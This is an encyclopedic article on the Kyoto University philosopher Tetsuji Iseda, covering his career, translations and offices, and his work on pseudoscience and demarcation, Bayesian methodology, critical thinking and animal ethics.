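# Tetsuji Iseda: career and main works of a philosopher of science and ethicist at Kyoto University

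## Who is Tetsuji Iseda, and what posts has Iseda held?

Tetsuji Iseda (伊勢田哲治) is a Japanese philosopher of science and ethicist, and a professor at Kyoto University's Graduate School of Letters. Iseda has written books on pseudoscience, critical thinking, the treatment of animals and the history of the philosophy of science, and has co-edited a textbook on engineering ethics and a volume on the ethics of space exploration. The books are in Japanese, and Iseda's English publications are mostly journal papers.

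Philosophy of science studies how scientific methods work and how far their results deserve belief. Epistemology addresses the wider question of what knowledge is and how knowing something differs from guessing right. Applied ethics uses moral theory to address moral problems in particular practices, such as medicine, engineering or farming. Utilitarianism, a moral theory Iseda has written about since the 1990s, holds that the right act or rule is the one that produces the most welfare, counting everyone's equally.

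Kyoto University lists Iseda's interests under these headings, and the list is a fair map of the writings. In the philosophy of science it has:

- the demarcation problem, which is the question of what, if anything, separates science from non-science and pseudoscience;
- scientific realism, the view that successful theories describe things that really exist, even things nobody can observe;
- Bayesianism, the view that beliefs come in degrees that behave like probabilities and should be revised by Bayes' theorem as evidence arrives;
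- social epistemology, the study of knowledge as something that groups and institutions produce, as well as individuals.

In ethics, the profile lists both theoretical topics (utilitarianism, and whether sincerely judging an act right already involves some motive to do it) and practical ones (ethical questions about engineers and animals). In epistemology, it lists contextualism, the view that the standard a claim must meet to count as known depends on the context in which someone judges it. It also lists internalism, roughly the view that a believer must be able to identify by reflection whatever justifies their belief.

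### From ethics to the philosophy of science

*Curriculum Vitae of Tetsuji Iseda* lists a BA (1991) and an MA (1993) in philosophy from Kyoto University, both with a specialization in ethics. Iseda then entered Kyoto's doctoral programme and left without a degree after completing the required period of supervision, as was common in Japanese humanities programmes at the time. A Fulbright scholarship paid for study in the United States from autumn 1995 to spring 1997. Iseda received a PhD in philosophy from the University of Maryland in May 2001, with a specialization in the history and philosophy of science.

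The CV gives no reason for the change of field, but the titles of the early papers show that it began before Maryland, with work on Hilary Putnam, an American philosopher who contributed to both fields. In November 1993 Iseda spoke to an ethics society in western Japan on fact and value in Putnam's work, which denies that the two can be cleanly separated. Five months later, Iseda spoke at a philosophy of science colloquium on Putnam's permutation argument, which holds that we could reshuffle what all our words refer to without changing which sentences are true. In 1995 the journal *Kagaku Tetsugaku* published Iseda's paper on whether anyone had refuted metaphysical realism (the idea that the world is the way it is independently of how we describe it). During the same two years Iseda also wrote on Japan's organ transplant bill and the ethics of DNA testing, so Iseda did not drop one subject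 to take up the other.

Iseda continued to work on ethics in the United States. *Writings in English* lists several of Iseda's short essays from 1996. One is about why people in John Rawls's "original position", where they choose the rules of a society without knowing their own place in it, should pick the rules whose worst outcome is least bad. Another is about John Locke's proviso that whoever claims unowned goods must leave enough for others. A third is a reply to the philosopher David Copp from the standpoint of R. M. Hare, the Oxford utilitarian.

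From 1997 Iseda worked mainly in the philosophy of science. Iseda held a research assistantship with Maryland's Committee on the History and Philosophy of Science until the spring of 1999. Iseda also assisted Frederick Suppe in the introductory philosophy of science course for two semesters, then taught it alone in the autumn of 1998. That October, at the biennial meeting of the Philosophy of Science Association in Kansas City, Iseda gave a paper on use-novelty, the question of whether evidence supports a theory more strongly if it was not used to build the theory. The printed version appeared in the journal *Philosophy of Science* in 1999.

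Suppe, known for work on the structure of scientific theories, chaired the dissertation committee. The other members were Raymond Martin, Chris Cherniak, George Ritzer and Samuel Kerstein. The stated aim of the dissertation, "Socialization of Epistemology", was to improve relations between epistemology and the sociologists who study science, which explains the choice of Ritzer, a sociologist. A Japanese book with much the same title followed in 2004.

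### Nagoya, Pittsburgh and Kyoto

Nagoya University's School of Informatics and Sciences hired Iseda in October 1999, nineteen months before Iseda completed the doctorate. The post was lecturer in the Japanese ranking, which the CV gives in English as assistant professor. Iseda was promoted to associate professor in the summer of 2002, then moved to Nagoya's Graduate School of Information Science in April 2003 and stayed there until March 2008.

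Neither appointment was in a faculty of letters, which may have influenced Iseda's move into engineering ethics, a subject that had not been part of either the Kyoto or the Maryland degree. It became one of Iseda's main subjects at Nagoya, partly through the philosopher Kazuhisa Todayama, who led two successive government-funded projects on teaching it between 2001 and 2007. Iseda took part in both, and in 2004 co-edited a textbook with Todayama and Kotaro Kuroda. Iseda and Todayama also argued publicly about scientific realism, in emails that a Kodansha magazine printed in six instalments from 2006 to 2009.

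From October 2003 to April 2004 Iseda was a visiting scholar at the University of Pittsburgh's Center for Philosophy of Science, on a scholarship from the Japanese education ministry. Iseda worked in both philosophy of science and ethics during the visit. In October Iseda gave a talk at the centre's lunchtime colloquium on epistemological internalism and whether it applies to science. In February Iseda commented on a paper about data privacy at a meeting of the Association for Practical and Professional Ethics in Cincinnati.

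Iseda's books from this period alternate in much the same way. Between 2003 and 2008 Iseda published four as sole author: one on pseudoscience, the one drawn from the dissertation, a paperback on philosophical thinking, and an introduction to ethics that starts from animals. Iseda also co-edited a volume on bioethics and utilitarianism, published in 2006.

Kyoto University appointed Iseda associate professor in April 2008 and full professor in April 2022. *教員*, the staff page of the programme in philosophy and history of science, lists Iseda as its philosopher of science and Kenji Ito as its historian. It gives Iseda's specialisms as social epistemology, confirmation theory (how evidence supports hypotheses), realism, the philosophy of social science and the ethics of science and technology. Recent course lists show Iseda teaching lectures and seminars on the philosophy of science, engineering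 ethics for the Faculty of Engineering, a graduate course on critical thinking about science, technology and society, and part of the university's courses on space. The university's profile names five doctoral theses that Iseda examined. Iseda was chief examiner for two, on prewar Japanese telecommunications engineering and early personal computer users, and a second examiner for three, on J. S. Mill's utilitarian liberalism, Descartes's moral philosophy and the ethics of care.

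Iseda has also held posts outside Kyoto University. Iseda was an external researcher at the National Museum of Ethnology from 2012 to 2015 and again from 2016 to 2020, and spoke there in 2017 to a joint project on whaling. In 2025 Iseda spent three months at National Yang Ming Chiao Tung University in Taiwan and the next three at Dongguk University in South Korea. Iseda's joint-researcher post at the International Research Center for Japanese Studies runs from April 2026 to March 2027.

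### The translations

Iseda has also translated a range of philosophers into Japanese, starting with Hare. A Japanese edition of *Moral Thinking* appeared in April 1994 under the direction of Soshichi Uchii and Tomosaburo Yamauchi, with Iseda translating chapters 3 and 4. In chapter 3 Hare imagines an "archangel" with unlimited knowledge and no bias, who can work out the best act in every case, and a "prole" with all the human weaknesses, who has to live by rules. Real people are somewhere in between. Hare therefore argues, in his two-level theory, that people should follow simple moral rules in daily life and use utilitarian reasoning to choose and revise those rules.

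Iseda published a paper on Hare's derivation of utilitarianism in 1996 and proposed a revision of Hare's two-level theory in 2008. In a 2018 talk in Shanghai, "Meta Bayesianism: an application of two level theory to scientific methodology", Iseda applied this idea from the ethics training to the philosophy of science. Iseda has also used epistemology in ethics, and a 2011 paper on why animal rights persuade people borrows its contextualism from that field.

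Bernard Williams, by contrast, was one of utilitarianism's best-known critics. Williams objected that the theory can require people to give up the commitments that make them who they are, and so lose their integrity. Iseda supervised the August 2019 Japanese translation of *Moral Luck*, a collection of Williams's papers from 1973 to 1980, and translated six of its chapters; Naomi Tsuruta and Satoshi Eguchi translated the rest. Iseda had already given a talk in December 2005 on what "Williams-like integrity" could contribute to the professional integrity of engineers.

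The third large translation, in the philosophy of science, is the 2015 Japanese edition of Rachel Cooper's *Psychiatry and Philosophy of Science*, which Iseda supervised with the psychiatrist Toshiya Murai. The book examines how far psychiatry resembles other sciences. Iseda's smaller translations include single chapters of books by Jonathan Glover (1996) and Michael Smith (2006), and the entries on animal welfare and vegetarianism for a Japanese edition of an encyclopedia of bioethics (2007).

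### Offices, prizes and grants

Kyoto University updated its profile of Iseda on 17 May 2026, and at least one of the offices in it has since reached the end of its term. The main ones are these:

| Office | Term |
|---|---|
| President, Philosophy of Science Society, Japan | April 2019 – March 2025 |
| President, Japanese Association for the Contemporary and Applied Philosophy | June 2024 – May 2026 |
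| Member, UNESCO's World Commission on the Ethics of Scientific Knowledge and Technology (COMEST) | 2024 – 2027 |
| Head, Kyoto University's centre for education and research in applied philosophy and ethics | April 2025 – March 2027 |
| Board member, Philosophical Association of Japan | June 2025 – May 2027, after earlier terms |

For ten months, Iseda was president of two national societies at once. Iseda has been involved with the applied philosophers' society since its start, joining its board in 2008, speaking at its first annual conference in 2009 and serving as its secretary-general from 2012 to 2015. COMEST is an advisory body, and Iseda has presented its report on the ethics of outer space at meetings in Japan.

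From May 2017 to March 2025, Iseda sat on the Kyoto University Hospital committee that reviews clinical research. Iseda has also been on the university's research ethics and safety committee since 2019, with a current term that runs to March 2027, and has been a director of APRIN, a Japanese association that promotes research integrity, since June 2020.

Iseda has won two prizes. The Japan Association for Philosophy of Science, which is a different body from the society Iseda led, gave its association award to the paper "Near Triviality of Conclusive Reasons", published in the association's own journal in 2005. Iseda dates the award to 2006, while the university's profile lists it twice, under June 2005 and under 2006. It seems most likely that there was a single award in 2006, because the profile also lists the other prize twice. That prize is the Kakiuchi Award of the Japan Society for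 Science and Technology Studies, which Iseda received in November 2013.

Sources also disagree on the date of the animal ethics manga that Iseda wrote with the artist Natsutaka. The CV gives 2013, but the university gives November 2015. The later date is almost certainly right, because the National Institute of Informatics' database of government research grants and their outputs also gives 2015 and links the book to a grant with a 2015 number.

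That database is also a good guide to what Iseda has chosen to work on, since principal investigators propose their own subjects. The grants Iseda has led were for teaching engineering ethics through engineers' pride (from 2005), a Japanese animal ethics built from historical texts (2007), critical thinking combined with the social study of science (2009), nineteenth-century English philosophy of science (2015) and the history of the realism debate (2018). After 2012, the subjects shifted from practical and teaching questions to history.

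The current grant seems to bring the two together. It runs from April 2025 to March 2029 under the title 社会派科学哲学の構築, listed in English as "Foundation of Socially-Relevant Philosophy of Science". Its keywords are evidence-based policy making, research ethics and the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers and scientists who met in Vienna in the 1920s and 1930s and shaped much of modern philosophy of science. Iseda had already called for a revival of socially relevant philosophy of science in 2017, in the opening chapter of a volume on science and technology after the Cold War. Iseda is also a member of two other projects that began in April 2025, one on hunting and animal ethics in Japan, Africa and northern Europe, and one on public opinion of technologies with both civilian and military uses.

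## How does Iseda judge whether a claim deserves belief?

Iseda's first book as sole author, *疑似科学と科学の哲学* (Pseudoscience and the Philosophy of Science, 2003), introduces the philosophy of science through practices whose scientific status is disputed. These include astrology, research into psychic powers, Chinese medicine and creation science, which presents the biblical account of creation as a scientific theory. Critics call these practices pseudoscience, meaning that they present themselves as scientific but fail the standards of science. Iseda asks why, and whether anyone can draw a line between them and science at all.

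### Why falsifiability is not enough

The demarcation problem in its modern form comes from the philosopher Karl Popper, who proposed falsifiability as the dividing line. He held that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation would show it to be false. His main targets were psychoanalysis and Marxism. In *心理学における疑似科学と誤用* (Pseudoscience and Misuse in Psychology), an article from January 2026, Iseda illustrates the objection with Freud's theory of slips of the tongue. If making a certain slip is evidence of a hidden desire, then not making it should be evidence against that desire. But a Freudian can say that the superego, the mind's internal censor, repressed the desire, and that there must have been a desire to repress. The missing slip then also supports the theory, and a theory that can explain every outcome in this way doesn't predict any of them.

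Most philosophers who work on the problem now agree that Popper's test fails, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pseudoscience and the Demarcation Problem*. One difficulty is that good scientists often keep a theory that an observation seems to contradict. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers kept Newton's theory, looked for another planet, and found Neptune. Another difficulty is that a bad theory can be falsifiable. Iseda's example is the popular Japanese belief that blood type shapes personality.

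A doctor, Kimata Hara, first suggested a link between blood type and personality in 1916, soon after the discovery of the ABO groups. The psychologist Takeji Furukawa took up the idea before the war and won some supporters, then lost them as criticism mounted. In the 1970s the writer Masahiko Nomi revived Furukawa's theory and set off a boom, which left behind sayings such as "type A people are meticulous." Some employers reportedly asked job applicants for their blood type, though Iseda says it is unclear how far this went. Psychologists who collected data properly found no consistent correlation. The slight correlations they found could be due to the media, since people who keep hearing what their type is like may come to describe themselves that way.

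So the hypothesis is falsifiable, and researchers have come close to falsifying it, which means Popper's test can't exclude it. Iseda still sees strong grounds for calling the present-day version pseudoscience, because since the 1970s its advocates have asserted a correlation without sound data, and have continued after critics pointed this out. Iseda doesn't extend that verdict to Furukawa, who worked before researchers had established statistical survey methods. On this view, a hypothesis can start as science and become pseudoscience without changing its content, as the knowledge around it and its supporters' behaviour change. Iseda says philosophers never settled the matter for psychoanalysis, and declines to settle it in the article.

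### An answer without a line

In 1983 the American philosopher Larry Laudan argued that philosophers should give up on demarcation, because no set of features belongs to all sciences and only to them. In *多次元的連続分類法とプラグマティック・アプローチによって科学を決める方法* (2017), Wataru Sasaki notes that this criticism is considered powerful, but that some philosophers have recently reopened the problem because pseudoscience still has to be dealt with in practice. Iseda kept working on the problem. In slides from December 2010, excerpted on the bookmarking service Hatena, Iseda responds to Laudan with a "pragmatic approach" and then proposes a "meta-Bayesian" solution.

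Iseda's memo for a March 2007 workshop on qualitative research in psychology already contains the basic idea of solving the demarcation problem without drawing a line. There can be clear cases on both sides of a vague border. Telling them apart takes an overall judgement, since no single criterion is enough. Iseda adds that nobody can have a duty to do the impossible, so critics can't demand a method that the subject matter makes unusable. This matters for qualitative researchers, who study subjects, such as individual experience, that may not allow large controlled experiments.

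From this Iseda derives the rule that there is strong reason to regard a field as pseudoscientific if its practitioners deliberately ignore better methods of answering its questions and reach conclusions very different from the ones those methods would have given.

The rule fits Iseda's verdicts on blood type. Furukawa couldn't have used survey methods that didn't exist yet, but later advocates could have, and they would have got a different answer. But the rule is hard to apply. The word "deliberately" makes the charge depend on motives, so a sincere but badly trained practitioner might escape it. The rule also assumes that we can already tell which of two methods is better, and Bayesianism is meant to help with that judgment.

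Other philosophers who accept that there is no simple line have drawn up checklists for judging how scientific a field is. Iseda says one of the most important items is whether the field has collective arrangements for criticizing research, such as peer review. Iseda sees this as falsifiability at the level of the group, so Popper's idea remains as one consideration among several. The checklist approach also suits the state of the debate, since philosophers agree much more about particular cases than about general criteria, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Science and Pseudo-Science* (2008). Nunes (2025), in *Uma visão gradualista na fronteira das ciências*, reviews a new Cambridge book by Dániel Bárdos and Adam Tamas Tuboly that treats the difference between science and pseudoscience as a matter of degree rather than a sharp boundary.

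### Bayesianism as a way to compare methods

Bayes' theorem is the rule by which Bayesians revise their degrees of belief. For a hypothesis H and a piece of evidence E, it is:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

P(H) is how probable someone thinks H is before seeing the evidence E, and P(H | E) is how probable they should think it afterwards. P(E | H) is how probable the evidence would be if H were true. Odds are often easier to work with. The odds on H after the evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, P(E | H) / P(E | not H), which is how many times as probable the evidence is if H is true as it is if H is false.

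In an example with invented numbers, two people disagree about whether a herbal remedy shortens colds. The believer puts the probability that it does at 80%, and the sceptic at 5%. Both accept that a certain kind of trial would favour the remedy 80% of the time if it works and 10% of the time if it doesn't, a likelihood ratio of 8. The sceptic starts at odds of 1 to 19, so one favourable trial moves the odds to 8 to 19, a probability of about 30%.

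| | Believer | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Before any trial | 80% | 5% |
| After one favourable trial | 97% | 30% |
| After two | 99.6% | 77% |
| After three | 99.95% | 96% |

The believer and the sceptic started 75 points apart and end less than 4 points apart. Suppose that instead of running a trial, the seller collects letters from satisfied customers. Most colds clear up anyway, so the seller would get such letters 95% of the time if the remedy works and 90% if it doesn't. The likelihood ratio is barely above 1, so the believer moves to 81% and the sceptic to 5.3%, and they can keep disagreeing almost indefinitely.

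The convergence in the table requires both people to agree on how reliable the trials are, and the trials to be independent of each other. Neither person can start with a degree of belief of zero, because evidence can't raise it from there, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* notes.

The theorem also makes Popper's complaint about Freud more precise. Someone's present belief in H has to be the average of what they would believe after seeing E and after not seeing it, weighted by how likely each outcome is. If a slip of the tongue raises the probability of a hidden desire, the absence of the slip has to lower it, at least a little, so a Freudian can't consistently count both as support.

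Iseda (2015), in *Bayesianism as a Set of Meta-criteria and Its Social Application*, uses these ideas to judge the methods of science, which is why the criteria are "meta". A method is good if it simulates Bayesian updating. Other things being equal, the better of two such methods is the one with more discriminatory power, as measured by the likelihood ratio. This is why the trial in the illustration is better than the letters. Researchers don't have to calculate any probabilities. They can follow the ordinary rules of their field and use Bayesian reasoning when they need to assess or change those rules. Iseda models this arrangement on Hare's two-level theory.

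Iseda applies the same test to scientific institutions and calls this Social Bayesianism. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one journal accepts 60% of the sound papers it receives and 20% of the unsound ones, while another accepts 90% and 60%. Publication in the first journal multiplies the odds that a paper is sound by 3, and publication in the second by only 1.5. But the first journal also rejects 40% of sound papers, while the second rejects only 10%, so the comparison depends heavily on the condition "other things being equal".

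The paper's main application is to diversity in science, where Iseda uses Bayesian reasoning to find some conditions under which diversity helps a field gain knowledge. The journal example suggests why conditions are needed. If two referees make their mistakes independently and each one's approval has a likelihood ratio of 3, approval from both has a ratio of 9, but if the second referee has exactly the same blind spots as the first, the second approval adds nothing. A field therefore gains from different viewpoints when the people who hold them check each other's work, and much less when they split into camps that don't read each other. Iseda had already raised the issue in a 2011 paper on American sociology, and gave a talk in 2012 on diversity as a means of mutual checking.

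Iseda has worked on some of the well-known objections to Bayesianism since graduate school. A seminar paper from December 1995 is about the problem of old evidence. If scientists already know E for certain, P(E) is 1 and the theorem leaves their belief in H unchanged. Yet physicists saw an oddity in Mercury's orbit that they had known about for decades as strong support for Einstein's theory of gravity, because the theory explained it. Another objection is that the probability calculus gives every mathematical truth a probability of 1, although it is reasonable to be unsure about an unproved theorem. Kyoto University's profile lists a 2025 talk by Iseda on how "practical Bayesianism" could allow for such doubt. These objections are somewhat less serious when the theorem is used to assess methods, since a method only has to approximate the ideal. But the ideal itself still has these problems,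 and estimating the likelihoods for a real journal or laboratory would be very hard.

### Making room for sociology

Social Bayesianism continues the project of Iseda's Maryland dissertation and of *認識論を社会化する* (Socializing Epistemology, 2004). Sociologists of scientific knowledge explain what scientists believe by social factors such as interests and training, and some of them explain true and false beliefs in the same way. Many philosophers took this as an attack on the rationality of science, because it seems to leave evidence out of the explanation. In the 2004 book, Iseda introduces social epistemology and asks how epistemologists and philosophers of science can use sociologists' theories and findings. An earlier paper, from 2001, surveys the sociologists' work and distinguishes two approaches within it, one of which is about social causation. The later Bayesian test suggests one way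 to combine the two fields. For example, rivalry between two laboratories is a social cause of what their members believe, but if it leads each to look for errors in the other's results, it also makes their beliefs more likely to be true. Sociologists can find out whether the rivalry has this effect, and epistemologists can explain why the effect matters.

### How much to doubt

Iseda published the paperback *哲学思考トレーニング* (Training in Philosophical Thinking) in July 2005 and has since written and spoken regularly about critical thinking, the skill of examining a claim and its reasons before accepting or rejecting it. In a 2008 talk, Iseda presented critical thinking as joint work and connected it with the principle of charity, the principle that we should read an argument in its most reasonable form before criticizing it.

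In notes on *知識の哲学* (The Philosophy of Knowledge) by a colleague, Kazuhisa Todayama, Iseda numbers six of the book's conclusions, including that a new epistemology must be socialized and that it won't have belief as its central concept. Iseda then asks of each whether the book's analysis supports it. Notes on a later Todayama book begin with praise. Iseda also wrote a critical review of a book by another colleague, Nobuhiro Minaka, explaining that it was more like a bug report and wasn't meant to deny the book's overall value.

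The same steps work on everyday arguments. Suppose someone says, "My three type A colleagues are all tidy, so blood type affects character." Taken literally, the argument fails, but a charitable listener can supply the missing premise, that these colleagues are typical of type A people, and weaken the conclusion to a claim about tendencies. The listener can then test the argument by asking whether the speaker overlooked any untidy type A colleagues and whether the type B colleagues are just as tidy.

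A critic can always ask for one more reason, and if we had to answer every such demand, we would never be entitled to believe anything. The title of a 2014 talk by Iseda refers to the "irrationality" of unlimited critical thinking, and a 2015 magazine piece is about how to doubt "appropriately". Contextualism offers a way to set the limit, by letting the standard for knowledge vary with the situation. If I remember that the bank opens on Saturdays, that is enough for me to know it when little depends on it. If I will lose my house unless I pay in a cheque this Saturday, the standard is higher and I should check. A philosopher who asks whether I might be dreaming raises the standard so far that I no longer count as knowing much, but that doesn't show that I was wrong to claim knowledge in the ordinary conversation.

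This may let people pick whichever context suits them. An employer who asks about blood types might say it is only a bit of fun. The natural reply is that the standard depends on the stakes, not on the speaker's attitude. Iseda makes a similar distinction in the 2026 article, but about when to object to a mistake. Loose talk about IQ in quiz shows and casual conversation may seem harmless. Blood-type discrimination in hiring calls for a response, and so does careless use of ideas that have been used to support discrimination.

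*科学技術をよく考える* (Thinking Carefully about Science and Technology, 2013) is a workbook that applies critical thinking to public disputes about science. Iseda edited it with Todayama, Masashi Shirabe and Yuko Murakami. Its topics include genetically modified crops, breast cancer screening, global warming and earthquake prediction. In all of these, people have to decide how far to trust experts whose work they can't check themselves.

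### When open debate does harm

*倫理思考トレーニング* (Training in Ethical Thinking, September 2025) extends the training to ethics. It includes a discussion of the "division of contexts" (文脈の分業), which Iseda had been proposing since at least 2005. According to the 2026 article, not all academic debate should be open to everyone, because some debates are so easy to misunderstand that researchers should hold them at a certain distance from the public. Iseda compares the barrier to a semipermeable membrane, which keeps half-finished and easily misread findings in and lets out versions that are harder to misread. Technical vocabulary already forms part of this barrier, because outsiders find it hard to follow.

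Iseda's example is research on how far intelligence is innate or inherited. People readily connect cleverness with heredity, and claims about hereditary differences between groups have long fed discrimination, so even a finding published with careful warnings may do harm. Behind the membrane, researchers could argue freely without worrying about how each remark will sound outside. Judging such a claim extends to moral argument because, besides asking whether the evidence supports it, researchers have to ask what will happen if they make it in front of a particular audience and whether they would be responsible for the result.

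Iseda's own history of IQ raises a problem for the membrane. In the early twentieth century, experts believed the tests measured a hereditary general intelligence, though anyone looking at the questions now can see that cultural background and familiarity with such tasks affected the scores. Immigrants' low scores then seem to have influenced opinion and legislation against immigration. Iseda says we could see this as psychologists misunderstanding their own theory. A membrane would not have prevented that mistake, and might have kept out the critics who could have corrected it. It is also hard to reconcile with the value Iseda places on mutual checking, unless the people inside the membrane are a varied group. Someone also has to decide what passes through, and the public has to trust whoever does.

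Iseda also thinks the research community has a collective responsibility to warn the public where pseudoscience or misuse is doing harm. He thinks this is too heavy a burden for individual researchers and that learned societies should take the lead. Citizens need to know some basics, such as the difference between correlation and causation, to understand these warnings.

### A physicist's objections and a longer history

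Scientists have sometimes doubted whether philosophers have anything useful to tell them. Iseda replies to the physicist Yasushi Suto's objections to the philosophy of science in their dialogue *科学を語るとはどういうことか* (What Does It Mean to Speak of Science?), published in 2013 and enlarged in 2021.

In October 2013 Iseda also began a monthly series on the history of the philosophy of science for a newsletter of the publisher Minerva. It ran for 36 instalments, until September 2016. The series began with the origins of the "scientist". Eight instalments covered the controversy over induction, the step from observed cases to general laws. Another six covered critical thinking in the nineteenth century, and the last two led up to logical positivism, the philosophy of the Vienna Circle. In November 2018 Minerva published Iseda's history of the field, *科学哲学の源流をたどる* (Tracing the Origins of the Philosophy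 of Science), whose subtitle describes it as the hundred-year history of a research tradition.

Philosophers of science often date their subject from the Vienna Circle. In a 2015 paper on nineteenth-century philosophy of science, Iseda accepts that there is a good reason for this, because members of the circle and their associates moved to Britain and the United States and set up the graduate programmes that made it an academic field. But philosophers were already studying the methods and metaphysics of science before then, and Iseda rereads British debates of the mid-nineteenth century in the light of present-day ones. Historians tend to be suspicious of this approach, and a 2013 paper by Iseda had asked whether "Whig history", which treats the past as a march towards the present, is really unacceptable. The treatment of Furukawa suggests that Iseda would accept using later ideas to understand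 what earlier researchers were doing, but would consider it an anachronism to call them unscientific for not using methods that nobody had yet developed.

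## What does Iseda say people owe to animals?

Iseda's main book on this subject, *動物からの倫理学入門* (Introduction to Ethics through Animals, 2008), is also an introduction to moral theory. Disputes about animals are useful for teaching moral theory because people who argue about animals soon have to explain what makes an act wrong in general, and why that explanation should apply only to human beings. Iseda's later paper *動物福祉と供養の倫理* (Animal Welfare and the Ethics of Memorial Rites, 2016) covers much of the same material more briefly and refers readers to the book for a systematic treatment.

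### Welfare, rights and liberation

Animal welfare is the view that people should treat the animals they use well. Scientists and farmers have led much of the work on it. Its best-known principles are the "three Rs" of the 1950s, which are for researchers to replace animals with other methods where they can, reduce the number they use, and refine their procedures to cause less pain. The animal rights movement holds that some uses are wrong however well people treat the animals. It wants to end, or nearly end, factory farming and animal experiments, and it condemns fur and sport hunting. It calls denying animals all rights because of their species "speciesism", a word that the campaigner Richard Ryder coined and the Australian philosopher Peter Singer made popular. Iseda uses "animal liberation" for the philosophical case behind the movement, made chiefly by Singer and the American philosopher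 Tom Regan.

Iseda thinks animal welfare improved from the 1980s in large part because of the animal rights movement. Campaigners publicized the conditions in laboratories and farms, sometimes with secretly shot film. Researchers and farmers who wanted to keep public support then had to show that regulation could reduce the suffering without abolishing their work. Iseda admits this is hard to prove, but points out that hardly anyone mentioned the three Rs until the 1970s, and that they spread quickly once the movement grew.

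Students can also compare Singer's and Regan's moral theories. Singer is a utilitarian who counts getting what one wants as a benefit and gives an animal's wants the same consideration as a person's. Regan is a deontologist, who judges an act mainly by what kind of act it is and only secondarily by its results. He says we must respect every "subject of a life", a being with beliefs, desires, memories and a character, which includes most mammals. The two theories differ on painless killing. According to Singer, an animal with no idea of itself or of the future can't want to go on living, so killing it isn't in itself a harm, although most of the ways people use animals make them suffer. A student who finds Singer's view of killing hard to accept has a reason to take Regan seriously.

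### The argument from marginal cases

Both philosophers rely on universalizability, the principle that someone who makes a moral judgement about one case is committed to the same judgement about every case like it in the morally important respects. Iseda's example is an opposition politician who says that a prime minister must resign over a gaffe. If the politician's party later takes power and its prime minister makes a similar gaffe, the politician has to call for that resignation too, or the original demand wasn't a moral judgement.

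The argument that people can't exclude all animals from moral protection then goes like this:

1. Every human being has basic rights, including a right not to be harmed.
2. Anyone who denies such a right to all animals has to name a difference that justifies this.
3. Whatever ability they name, such as speaking a language or understanding an agreement, some human beings have no more of it than a dog has. Iseda mentions infants and people with dementia or mental disabilities. Philosophers call these "marginal cases".
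4. If lacking the ability deprives the dog of the right, then by universalizability it deprives these people of it too.
5. But they do have the right. So the ability can't justify the difference, and the dog must have something like a right not to be harmed.

One reply is that species, unlike races, have a basis in biology. Iseda takes this as a claim that genetic differences can justify different moral treatment, and objects that a racist could say the same about the genes for skin colour. A critic who accepts the appeal to genes against animals but not against other people seems to be applying a double standard.

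Another reply is that animal liberation is unrealistic, since human life depends on using animals, whereas society has already rejected racism and sexism. Iseda answers that a slave owner two hundred years ago could equally have called abolition unrealistic. If slavery wasn't justified by the fact that people practiced it, neither is animal farming.

A critic could also say that we owe infants and dementia patients protection because they are members of our families and societies. Iseda's account of universalizability leaves room for this, because someone who says "I am responsible for you because of our special relationship" can consistently deny being responsible for a stranger. But it would make human rights depend on relationships, which is a serious drawback. *野生動物の生命はどれほど重要か* (How Important Are the Lives of Wild Animals?), a 2024 paper by 守邦惟, argues that relationships should still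 have some role, because if abilities alone settle what we owe, marginal cases lead to unacceptable treatment of some humans, and people acquire far too many duties to wild animals.

Iseda considers the argument a model of ethical reasoning, and its conclusion almost unavoidable for anyone who accepts human rights for everybody and rejects double standards. That still leaves the option of rethinking human rights, which Iseda explores in *マンガで学ぶ動物倫理* (Learning Animal Ethics through Manga, 2015). Its hero, a high school student called Rintaro, starts a detective agency for animals with a classmate. Their cases range from pet training to zoos, medical experiments and dolphin hunting, and a short lecture follows each one. In a 2016 review, the philosopher Koji Asano lists the six options that the last lecture offers:

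- insist, without explanation, that only humans have human rights;
- find a trait that gives humans their rights and that no other animal has;
- name a trait such as language, and accept that some humans have no rights;
- give equal rights to the animals that share the relevant trait;
- give animals rights of a lower grade;
- give up on rights and use utilitarianism.

Rintaro concludes that human rights and human dignity are conventions without foundation. The other characters disagree, but Iseda comments that, given the problems with the alternatives, this answer may not be far wrong. Asano suspects that it is close to Iseda's own view, and that Iseda would still accept human rights as an established convention.

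Asano also objects that accepting animal welfare, as Iseda appears to, leads to full animal rights, which Iseda appears to reject. Asano argues that if less pain is better, no pain must be best, and that killing an animal takes away its freedom to behave normally, which is one of the "five freedoms", another standard list in animal welfare. The argument about pain isn't decisive, because a utilitarian can agree that no pain would be best and still accept some for a large enough benefit. The argument about killing is harder to answer, because anyone who cares how well an animal's life goes has to explain why it doesn't matter if the life ends early, and Singer's explanation only works for animals that have no idea of the future.

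So a lot depends on what animals' minds are like. According to Kyoto University's profile, Iseda contributed a chapter in April 2025 on whether animals' emotions matter ethically, for a book about the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett. Barrett argues that the brain uses learned concepts to construct emotions such as fear from bodily feelings. If she is right, some animals may not feel fear as humans do, but they could still feel pain or distress, which is all Singer's argument requires. In the title of a 2003 chapter, Iseda asks whether neural networks can be happy. The chapter seems to be about human minds rather than machines, since its subtitle refers to the ethical implications of connectionism, which models the mind as a network of simple units, and eliminativism, which denies that beliefs and desires exist.

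### A utilitarianism for unsettled questions

Iseda's moral theory is a revision of Hare's two-level theory, in which people live by simple rules and use utilitarian reasoning to choose and revise them. Hare introduced the two levels in 1963 and developed them fully in 1981, according to the online profile *Richard M Hare*. Hare thought he could derive utilitarianism from universalizability, because a judgement that someone can accept from everybody's position must take account of what everybody wants.

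Iseda (1996), in *Preference Utilitarianism and Universalizability Thesis*, found Hare's argument for utilitarianism forceful but incomplete. Hare assumes that to know what another person's experience is like, we have to represent that person's preference to ourselves, and Iseda thinks Hare doesn't argue for this well enough. Even with that assumption, a small gap in the argument lets someone avoid the utilitarian conclusion. Iseda therefore starts from utilitarianism without claiming that logic forces everyone to accept it.

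In "Unsettled-Domain Utilitarianism" (2008), Iseda drops one of the two tasks Hare gave the utilitarian level, making new everyday rules, and keeps the other, settling conflicts between rules. He does this because many of the standard objections are about making rules. For example, utilitarian reasoning might replace the ban on killing innocent people with a ban on killing them unless two million others want them dead. Another worry, known as "Government House utilitarianism", is that an elite would work out the rules and teach them to everyone else. Hideyuki Yahata (2014), in *倫理学における判断力の問題（4）*, finds Iseda's change easy to accept, since even J. S. Mill probably couldn't have calculated the best set of rules for a whole society.

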